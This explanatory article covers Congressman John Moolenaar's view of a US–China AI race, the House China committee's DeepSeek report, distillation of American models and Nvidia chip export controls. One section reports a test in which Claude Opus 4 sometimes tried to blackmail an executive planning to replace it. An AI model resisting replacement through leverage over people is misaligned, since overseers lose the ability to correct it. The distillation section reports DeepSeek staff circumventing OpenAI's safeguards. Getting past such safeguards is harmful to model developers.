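# John Moolenaar on the US–China AI race, DeepSeek and chip exports

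## John Moolenaar, the House China committee and the idea of an AI race

John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, has chaired the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee, or House China committee) since April 2024. He believes that the United States and China are racing for leadership in artificial intelligence, and that the United States can lose by selling its technology, leaking it or failing to police it. That view has set him against Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, and at times against the Commerce Department under a president of his own party. The dispute has also reached the Senate, where members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

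Moolenaar is from Midland, Michigan. He earned a chemistry degree at Hope College in 1983 and worked as a chemist at Dow Chemical for eight months before he went into politics. He later earned a master's degree in public administration from Harvard. He served on Midland's city council, then for three terms in the Michigan House of Representatives and one in the state senate, and entered Congress in January 2015. The Speaker of the House chose him to lead the Select Committee when its first chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, left Congress. Moolenaar won re-election in November 2026 with 61 per cent of the vote.

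### What the committee can and cannot do

The House set up the Select Committee in January 2023 to investigate the economic, technological and security threat from the CCP and to recommend policy. It holds hearings, writes to companies and government departments, and publishes reports. It can also compel evidence, and in April 2025 it subpoenaed three Chinese telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. It cannot amend a bill or send one to the House floor. Its members introduce bills under their own names, and another committee decides what happens to them. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles bills on export controls, the rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. In April 2026 Foreign Affairs passed a package of export-control bills, including the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on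 China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

The committee's influence therefore comes mostly from exposure. According to ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024), by mid-2024 the committee's scrutiny had put Wall Street and Silicon Valley on notice about their investments in China, and its investigations had led the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages. The committee also led the drafting of the law that would force the video app TikTok out of Chinese ownership.

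The House China committee has thirteen Republicans and eleven Democrats. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member, the senior Democrat, until January 2026, when Ro Khanna of California replaced him. Relations between the parties on the committee have been closer than is usual in Congress. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of federal agencies.

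Moolenaar's chairmanship is about to end, because the majority party supplies the chairs and Democrats, who won the House in November 2026, take control in January 2027. The committee itself may not survive, since it is not permanent and the new House must decide whether to renew it. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair Foreign Affairs, is among those who want to place it under that committee, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, and Michael Wessel, a public affairs consultant, argue for keeping the committee but turning it towards human rights, rebuilding American industry and "a workable path to cooperation". Moolenaar called for its renewal on 9 November in the House Select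 Committee on China's *Moolenaar: The Select Committee on China Should Continue Its Bipartisan Work* (2026).

### The chips and the rules on selling them

Developers train a large AI model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's AI chips do thousands of these multiplications at once, and developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day, link many thousands of chips together. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, takes the same kind of hardware. A chip's performance depends on how fast it calculates, reads from memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips.

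Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. The H800 and H20 are weakened versions of the H100 for the Chinese market, while the H200 has more and faster memory. The next generation is Blackwell, followed by Rubin.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022. They required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The A100 and the H100 exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the H800, essentially an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced these limits with ones based only on calculating power, in total and relative to the size of the chip, which covered the H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but reads from memory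 faster, an advantage in inference. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world through its "diffusion rule", which the Trump administration dropped in May. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20. This was the first of several decisions on the H20, H200 and Blackwell, some of which tightened controls while others loosened them.

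### The race as Moolenaar describes it

Moolenaar made his case at greatest length on 25 June 2025, when he chaired a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The three witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Moolenaar called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and placed it at the centre of "a new Cold War". He said the balance of power "may very well be determined by who leads in AI".

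For Moolenaar, the prize is leadership in a technology that he expects to shape the economy, the armed forces and diplomacy for decades. He did not define an end point for the race, but Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat on the committee, did. Torres told the same hearing that the first country to reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably be the superpower of the century. Moolenaar's view assumes less because it does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence, but it also leaves unclear how anyone would know that the race was won.

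Moolenaar has given three reasons why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The first is the character of the CCP, which he says uses technology to "entrench authoritarian control". His example was DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that the committee reported on in April 2025. The second is military, and he has warned repeatedly against helping China's arms industry. Two days after the hearing, he added a third in a letter to the Commerce Department, which the House Select Committee on China summarises in *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025). The threat, he wrote, is also "who the Chinese are willing to share these immense capabilities with". Terrorists who wanted weapons of mass destruction used to need rare expertise, but a capable model could give them step-by-step instructions for a biological weapon.

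Clark gave that third reason some support when he said Anthropic's tests had found the same risks in DeepSeek's systems as in American ones, but without the safeguards that American companies add. The argument does not depend on China being ahead, though, because any capable model that a company publishes for free download can end up in the same hands. Beall told the committee that Chinese developers already download American models and run them on the chips they have.

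Moolenaar said in June 2025 that the United States led in talent, research and infrastructure. In April 2026 he said that China steals AI models "because it is behind us in the race for AI". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the committee that month that China was weak in capital, talent and semiconductors and so had to compete by illegitimate means. Of these American strengths, chips are the easiest for a government to withhold. Clark said the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", meaning computing power. He put China "multiple years" behind TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines used to produce them.

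Moolenaar's letter turned this into an eight-part framework, much of it about where computing power sits and who controls it:

- No more than 49 per cent of advanced American computing capacity should be overseas, and no more than 10 per cent in countries that are not treaty allies.
- Chips should report their location to the level of a city or state, and manufacturers should tell the Commerce Department about any diversion to China.
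- Companies should train all frontier models inside the United States.
- Agreements with other countries should limit total computing power instead of the number of chips.

Moolenaar is open to sharing some of the technology abroad. In May 2025 he told Axios that he wanted "strong guardrails" and technology agreements among like-minded countries, modeled on the trade pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada.

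His own witnesses described limits to what chip controls can do. Mahnken, who supports them, said they would not be sufficient, because the Chinese "are going to get better" over time. Controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, he said, because the technology was well defined and few people held it, which is hardly true of AI. Beall pointed out that controls act with a delay, because the government wrote its rules in 2022 but took a long time to enforce them, and chips kept flowing in the meantime. Torres raised the large amount of electricity that data centres need to run their chips. By his figures, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States a little over 50. Clark agreed that without energy "we lose this race".

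BIS can tighten or loosen its rules without a vote in Congress, and Moolenaar wants the main ones in statute. In an interview that CBS News broadcast on 15 November 2026, excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI: Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation* (2026), he said acts of Congress give "certainty for the private sector" and "continuity between administrations". He presented this as a way to make the Trump administration's good policies permanent, including its ban on selling China Blackwell and Rubin chips, which he called "crown jewels". He did not mention that a statute would bind the current president as much as the next one. That may be a less flattering reason for wanting one, since the Trump administration changed its own mind about the H20 within a few months of 2025.

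### Danger from the AI systems themselves

Several people at the June 2025 hearing spoke about losing control of AI, but Moolenaar did not. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill to require that human-level AI be "aligned with human values". Clark described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about that. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of an advanced system.

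Moolenaar said in his opening statement that AI brings "real risk" but did not say what kind. His questions were about chip smuggling, how to promote American technology while controlling exports, the lessons of the last Cold War, and immigration by skilled researchers. His letter to the Commerce Department mentions biological weapons, which is a case of people misusing AI, and none of its eight points concerns a system that escapes its makers' control. In the excerpts from his November 2026 interview, he discusses espionage, smuggling and China's military. He may have addressed loss of control elsewhere, but he does not do so in these sources.

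### Objections to the race framing, and the replies

Beall (2025) raised a friendly objection in testimony: "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two." The first is the contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage that Moolenaar describes. The second is the approach to superintelligence, which Beall called "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. A lead over China does not by itself protect anyone in the second race. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Peter Wildeford, who drew the same distinction and added mass unemployment as a separate problem.

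Stefan Bauschard (2026) went further in *The Race to What?*, which challenged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but whose questions apply equally to Moolenaar. Bauschard asked which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also asked how a small advantage in the best model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. If AI grows powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asked, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?" Bauschard accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but disputed that anyone has shown how a lead produces safety.

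Mike Elgan (2026) argues in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* that AI advances spread wherever they start. Chinese companies adopt open American models, hire talent, use proxies to get around the rules, and train their own systems on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American companies that rush ahead therefore help their rivals advance too. Moolenaar would accept most of these facts, since he complains about them himself, but he would conclude that the leaks need closing. The two disagree about whether that is possible, and the answer depends on how well enforcement has worked so far.

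Supporters of the race view have two main replies. Mahnken told the committee that the country could fail by taking "counsel of our fears" and slowing down, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks. Clark similarly said that Americans could manage such risks at home but "we can't manage this in China". The other reply is that a country that loses its lead might never regain it. In his *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Marc Thiessen (2026) quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argued that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more of them, whereas better AI systems help to build their successors, so the leader pulls further away.

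Brose's reply is the stronger of the two, but it works only if AI largely improves itself, which is the point at which Beall told the committee that "the danger starts". The more decisive a lead would be, the less reason there is to assume that the leader would stay in control of what it had built. Moolenaar's narrower argument avoids this problem. If AI makes the Chinese military stronger and China cannot yet make enough good chips, withholding chips has some value whatever happens with superintelligence. Beall and Clark both fear loss of control and want tighter chip controls. Beall also proposes two measures that Moolenaar's framework lacks. Washington would fund classified tests for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed close, open a narrow dialogue with Beijing on safeguards.

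Later events have weakened the case for Mahnken's suspicion about China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the CCP's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. A few days later Trump said that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting gives little further detail, and the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down.

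## The DeepSeek report and the inquiry into Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as o1, a model that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had announced only four months earlier. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the American App Store. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

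On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the Select Committee's report on the company. They accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and running on restricted Nvidia chips. Most of the evidence came from news reports, security researchers and an industry newsletter. The committee itself mainly added what American AI companies had told it, along with Chinese corporate records.

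### User data sent to China

DeepSeek's own privacy policy is the best evidence of how it handles user data. The app collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and the company sends them to China, where the law compels companies to share data with the authorities. Security researchers had also found that the app sent much of its data unencrypted, and the committee listed tracking tools in the app from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent.

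The link to the Chinese state is less certain. Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company, found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee admitted that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". But in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek's use of China Mobile "ensures" that Americans' data passes through networks under Chinese government control, which Feroot's finding does not establish.

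Moolenaar's announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went even further, saying that DeepSeek "covertly" funnels data to the Chinese Communist Party. But DeepSeek describes the practice in its privacy policy, so it is hardly hiding it, and the committee had shown only that the authorities could demand the data. The Democrats on the committee made the same claim in their own announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

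Both announcements also describe DeepSeek's owner as "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", but the full report applies that phrase to a government technology zone in Hangzhou where DeepSeek operates. The committee's other evidence of state ties was that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied under a researcher who works on drone swarms, and that his companies had connections to state-linked hardware distributors and a state laboratory.

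All the evidence on user data concerns DeepSeek's app and website. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek. Banning the app would therefore address most of this accusation, but the model would remain available.

### Censored answers

The committee wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot reportedly "alters or suppresses" answers on topics the CCP considers sensitive "in 85% of cases". The figure comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, by Ian Webster, who runs Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems. Webster assembled 1,360 prompts on subjects the CCP was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, with about 20 on each. He put them to DeepSeek's R1 model and counted the canned, nationalistic replies, which were easy to detect because R1 skipped its usual reasoning before giving them. R1 refused 1,156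 of the prompts, or 85 per cent.

Moolenaar's press release changed this to "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". That would mean DeepSeek distorts most of what it writes, including recipes and computer code. Webster measured only how often DeepSeek refused questions he had chosen because it would probably refuse them. The Democratic release omits the figure.

An accurate account would still have been damaging to DeepSeek. Webster found that most of the prompts R1 answered were not specific enough to China, so it refused almost every prompt that was about a forbidden subject. As the committee pointed out, Chinese rules also require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Webster did not measure subtler distortion, which would be harder for a user to notice than a patriotic refusal.

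Webster concluded that DeepSeek's censorship was present in the downloadable open model as well as the app, although he could easily get around it by asking for a work of fiction or setting the question in another country.

### Copying American models

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains another model to reproduce them. The technique is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to give smaller models some of R1's reasoning ability. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when its terms of use forbid it.

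The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done so, and American AI executives told it they had "high confidence" of this. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's phrasing resembled that of OpenAI's models. It said they had also used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee stated without qualification that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

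OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders could not check its evidence. But the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had reached a similar view in January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. According to Moolenaar's press release, DeepSeek was "trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The Democrats' release makes the same claim but with "likely trained", which is closer to the committee's finding.

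The accusation gained much more weight in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least late 2024 to produce training data for R1 and V3, the base model from which it built R1 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They also named Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies reached American models partly through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

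The advisory largely supports the committee's claims. However, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 during 2025, which could explain why other models on the list are newer than the original R1, but either the inclusion of these two or the stated period seems to be wrong.

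The agencies also went further than the committee by calling distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. Patel and colleagues had a higher opinion of DeepSeek's engineering. They credited the company with a method that cuts the memory needed to track a conversation by about 93 per cent, and expected Western companies to copy its published improvements almost immediately. Copied data probably saved DeepSeek time and money, but it does not explain inventions that its competitors lacked.

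Distillation is difficult to stop because copying looks much like ordinary use. The agencies advised American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. The government promised action in spring 2026, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would worry Chinese developers.

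### The 60,000 chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "appears to be powered by" Nvidia chips and "reportedly" used tens of thousands that were "currently restricted from export" to China. Its source was SemiAnalysis, which it credited with an estimate of at least 60,000 chips of four types. The export rules changed several times while DeepSeek and High-Flyer were buying, so the legality of each purchase depends on its date.

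| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Effectively never |

High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, according to Patel and colleagues. The government didn't tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 or H100 to China until August 2022, a few weeks before the broader October rules. The H20 was still legal to sell while the committee was working on its report, so the committee recommended adding it to the controls. So 50,000 of the 60,000 chips could have reached DeepSeek lawfully, if it bought the H800s before October 2023.

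The 10,000 H100s are harder to explain. They may have been smuggled, or DeepSeek may have used some of them in data centres outside China, which American rules allowed. Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had "access to" them, but added that it mostly runs its own data centres, which makes renting a less likely explanation for all 10,000. The committee also cited a fraud case in Singapore as evidence of smuggling to DeepSeek, although the Reuters headline in its footnotes attributes the case's link with Nvidia chips to media reports.

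"Currently restricted" was accurate, but it suggested lawbreaking where there may have been none. Both press releases went further, putting the whole estimate under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement" and claiming that DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". But SemiAnalysis's estimate covered all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared, including those for financial trading and for serving users. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. It later disclosed using 512 H800s for R1, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Both numbers are far below 60,000, although the true requirement was larger because they leave out the many experiments behind a finished model.

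Patel and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's large supply of chips mainly to the delay in export controls. This supports part of Moolenaar's case, since faster and stricter rules would have kept the H800s and H20s out of China. It also means that better enforcement of the existing rules would have stopped at most a minority of the chips.

Moolenaar's release includes a charge, "Corporate Complicity", that the Democratic release lacks. The charge is that Jensen Huang ordered a modified chip to exploit loopholes "after October 2023 restrictions". According to the committee's report, Huang gave that order in 2022, when Nvidia was preparing for the first controls. Designing a chip to stay within a legal limit was lawful in either year, though it made the policy less effective. Moolenaar's description of DeepSeek as "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" is also missing from the Democratic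 release.

### What the committee recommended

The committee's first recommendation was to expand export controls, enforce them better and deal with the risks of Chinese models. The committee wanted more money for BIS, controls on the H20 and on more chipmaking equipment, and limits on remote Chinese use of American chips. Chipmakers would report who uses their products, and chips exported to countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to be able to verify their location. People who reported violations could receive a share of the penalties. A federal agency would set security standards to protect American models from distillation and theft, and the government would stop buying Chinese AI.

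The other recommendation was to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise". The committee wanted the government to track China's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) by identifying the most important researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks. It wanted military planners to include advanced AI in their exercises and prepare for the possibility of an adversary gaining a decisive advantage before a conflict began. It also wanted to give national security more weight in export decisions by making the head of the Pentagon's technology security office a Senate-confirmed official.

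This part of the report is in tension with the rest. The committee called DeepSeek a warning that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating" despite American efforts to stop it, and it opened with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the United States led by about three months. Stopping copying and smuggling would be enough if they fully explained DeepSeek's success, but they may not, so it makes sense to prepare for surprise too.

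### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

On the day it published the report, the committee wrote to ask Nvidia about its large customers in 11 Asian countries, including China, and whether their chips had ended up with DeepSeek. It later obtained internal Nvidia records about DeepSeek. Moolenaar described the records in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

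According to the letter, Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which means adapting the training method and software to the chips' strengths and weaknesses. Good software can partly make up for the H800's slower links and so recover some of the performance lost to the export rules. Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for business customers, and had used R1 to write code for its own chips.

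According to an internal Nvidia document that Moolenaar quoted, V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours" for its full training. One GPU hour is one chip working for one hour, so the total comes to about 57 days on 2,048 chips. This total was already public. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a cost of $5.576 million at $2 per hour, which gives the same number of hours. He warned that the figure covers only the final successful run and leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, so it cannot fairly be compared with American companies' total costs. The letter's new information was that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek. The passages Moolenaar quoted do not show how much of the efficiency was due to Nvidia and how much to DeepSeek.

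Moolenaar linked this help to China's military by citing 2025 reports that PLA hospitals and mobilisation planning units had begun using DeepSeek's models, and that the PLA was testing them for command and intelligence work. Nvidia's records date from 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong. Moolenaar acknowledged that at the time "nothing in the public record" identified DeepSeek as a military contractor and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner. In the letter, he did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law.

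Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the PLA's use of them does not prove that DeepSeek works for the PLA. There is separate evidence that it does, since Reuters reported in 2025 that American officials believed DeepSeek was aiding China's military. The House Select Committee on China headed its announcement of the letter "Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army", which blurred the distinction between using Nvidia chips and using models that DeepSeek had trained on them. The letter describes the PLA using the models but gives no example of it using the chips.

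Nvidia replied that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that relying on American technology would make no sense for the Chinese military. This does not answer Moolenaar's point. If Nvidia helped to produce a better model, the PLA can benefit from it even if it runs the model on Chinese chips.

Moolenaar argued more broadly that nobody can reliably separate civilian from military customers in China, where the law compels companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Nvidia had dealt with an apparently civilian company whose work later reached the armed forces. He therefore asked Lutnick to tighten the new rule on H200 sales, which forbids military use, even if that stopped all sales. The DeepSeek case shows that checking a customer at the time of sale is not enough. It is weaker evidence for stopping chip sales, because the PLA used a model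 that DeepSeek had made freely available to anyone.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government

The committee's proposal to stop federal purchases of Chinese AI became a bill on 25 June 2025, the day of Moolenaar's hearing on the AI race. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that examines risks in government purchasing, would have 60 days to list AI systems that foreign adversaries produce or develop. These adversaries are currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*. The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. A company would count as foreign if people or organisations from an adversary country own 20 per cent of it. An owner could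 have a system removed from the list by proving that it did not come from an adversary country.

The bill would require agency heads only to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the systems on the list, though Moolenaar describes it as a ban. They could make exceptions for scientific research, for testing and analysis, for counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and to avoid endangering critical work. They would have to notify the budget office and Congress in writing of each exception.

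Krishnamoorthi, Torres and the Illinois Republican Darin LaHood were the bill's original co-sponsors. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a Senate version, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), with the same main provisions. The House sent its bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. *No Adversarial AI Act*, a page on the legislation tracker wtfvote.us, still lists that referral as the bill's latest action. Unless Congress passes the House bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

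The Trump administration's Department of Homeland Security used a 2018 law to order civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), but the government did not publish it until 20 October. Chen's *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (2026) reported that the news broke a day earlier, shortly after DeepSeek had released a new model. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, which a ban on the app alone would not cover. It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

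In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the DHS order and said his bill would extend it to "all foreign adversary AI models". The bill would cover far more companies, but the order is stricter about DeepSeek because it requires DeepSeek's removal.

Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. In his letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to write rules for them, citing a test by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had run R1 on its own computer, which kept its data away from China, but found that prompts mentioning subjects sensitive to the CCP made the model up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not determine why.

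Moolenaar returned to these models on 20 November 2026 with a joint investigation by his committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, which had begun in April with letters to American companies, including Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees also asked, in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whether American policy leaves businesses to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and "cheap, capable China-based alternatives".

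## Which AI chips and chipmaking machines may be sold to China

In 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. It later considered allowing sales of a weakened Blackwell chip, then approved the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Moolenaar supported the restrictions and opposed each move to loosen them.

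### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 15 April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Moolenaar's committee recommended the same control in its DeepSeek report the next day. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, largely for chips it could no longer sell.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to grant the licences after all. Four days later Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arguing that the department had been right to ban the H20 because the chip was well ahead of what China could mass-produce and was especially good at inference.

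In August Trump confirmed that, in return for export licences, Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. Moolenaar objected that the deal set a precedent by giving the government an incentive to license technology that improves China's AI. A licence is supposed to depend on whether a sale is safe, and a fee does not make a chip less useful to the PLA. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect.

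The deal raised little money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

The H20 calculates slowly, so Moolenaar's objection depends on how training and inference use a chip. During training, a chip processes many examples together and uses each number it fetches from memory in many multiplications, so calculating speed usually limits how fast training runs. During inference, the finished model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read much of the model from memory but does little arithmetic with each number, so the model's speed depends on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read from memory.

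The table uses Nvidia's specifications. The last column shows memory bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes, which is the most tokens per second that one chip could generate for a single user if it had to read a 70-gigabyte model for every token.

| Chip | Calculating speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Upper limit on tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
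| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | up to 8.0 | 114 |

The H100 calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20, but the H20 could write this answer about a fifth faster. The H20's advantage shrinks in a busy data centre, where a chip answers many users together and so does more arithmetic with each number it reads. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 learn partly by writing huge numbers of trial answers, so a good inference chip also helps with some kinds of training. Moolenaar was right that calculating speed alone understated what the H20 could do.

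### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025 Moolenaar proposed to Lutnick a "rolling technical threshold" as an alternative to deciding chip by chip. American companies would be allowed to sell China only chips marginally better than those China could make itself at scale, and the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. He also wanted to cap China's total AI computing power at 10 per cent of America's, because enough mediocre chips can do the work of fewer good ones.

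The proposal is partly consistent with the argument for exports, because Chinese companies could keep buying some American hardware. But its effect depends on how officials measure a chip's performance and how they define making one "at scale". For example, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, five times as many as the H20, but has memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, somewhat less than the H20's.

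It is also unclear how far the 910C counts as Chinese. In a 2026 report on China's access to American AI technology, the House Select Committee on the CCP said TSMC had made nearly three million chiplets, the components that do the calculating, for the Chinese company Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. The committee also cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found stockpiled foreign parts in every Huawei AI chip that anyone had publicly taken apart. If officials excluded chips with such parts, the threshold would be much lower.

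The threshold would also give companies that want to export a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. Moolenaar's committee now backs a bill based on the same idea. The SCALE Act would tie export limits to China's own production capacity.

### From a reduced Blackwell to the H200

On the day he confirmed the H20 deal, Trump said he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent of its performance removed. News reports identified it as the B30A, which would have about half the power of Nvidia's best Blackwell processor. In October, Trump said he might discuss Blackwell with Xi Jinping at their upcoming meeting. Before they met, Moolenaar compared selling such chips to China to giving Iran weapons-grade uranium. Trump said after the meeting that they had not discussed Blackwell, and the administration did not approve the B30A.

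On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Moolenaar warned that the CCP would use the chips to strengthen its military and surveillance. He also predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and try to drive the company out of business. His committee's own research finds that China's main difficulty is manufacturing, which fits poorly with that prediction, since buying H200s would not give Chinese factories the machines to make them.

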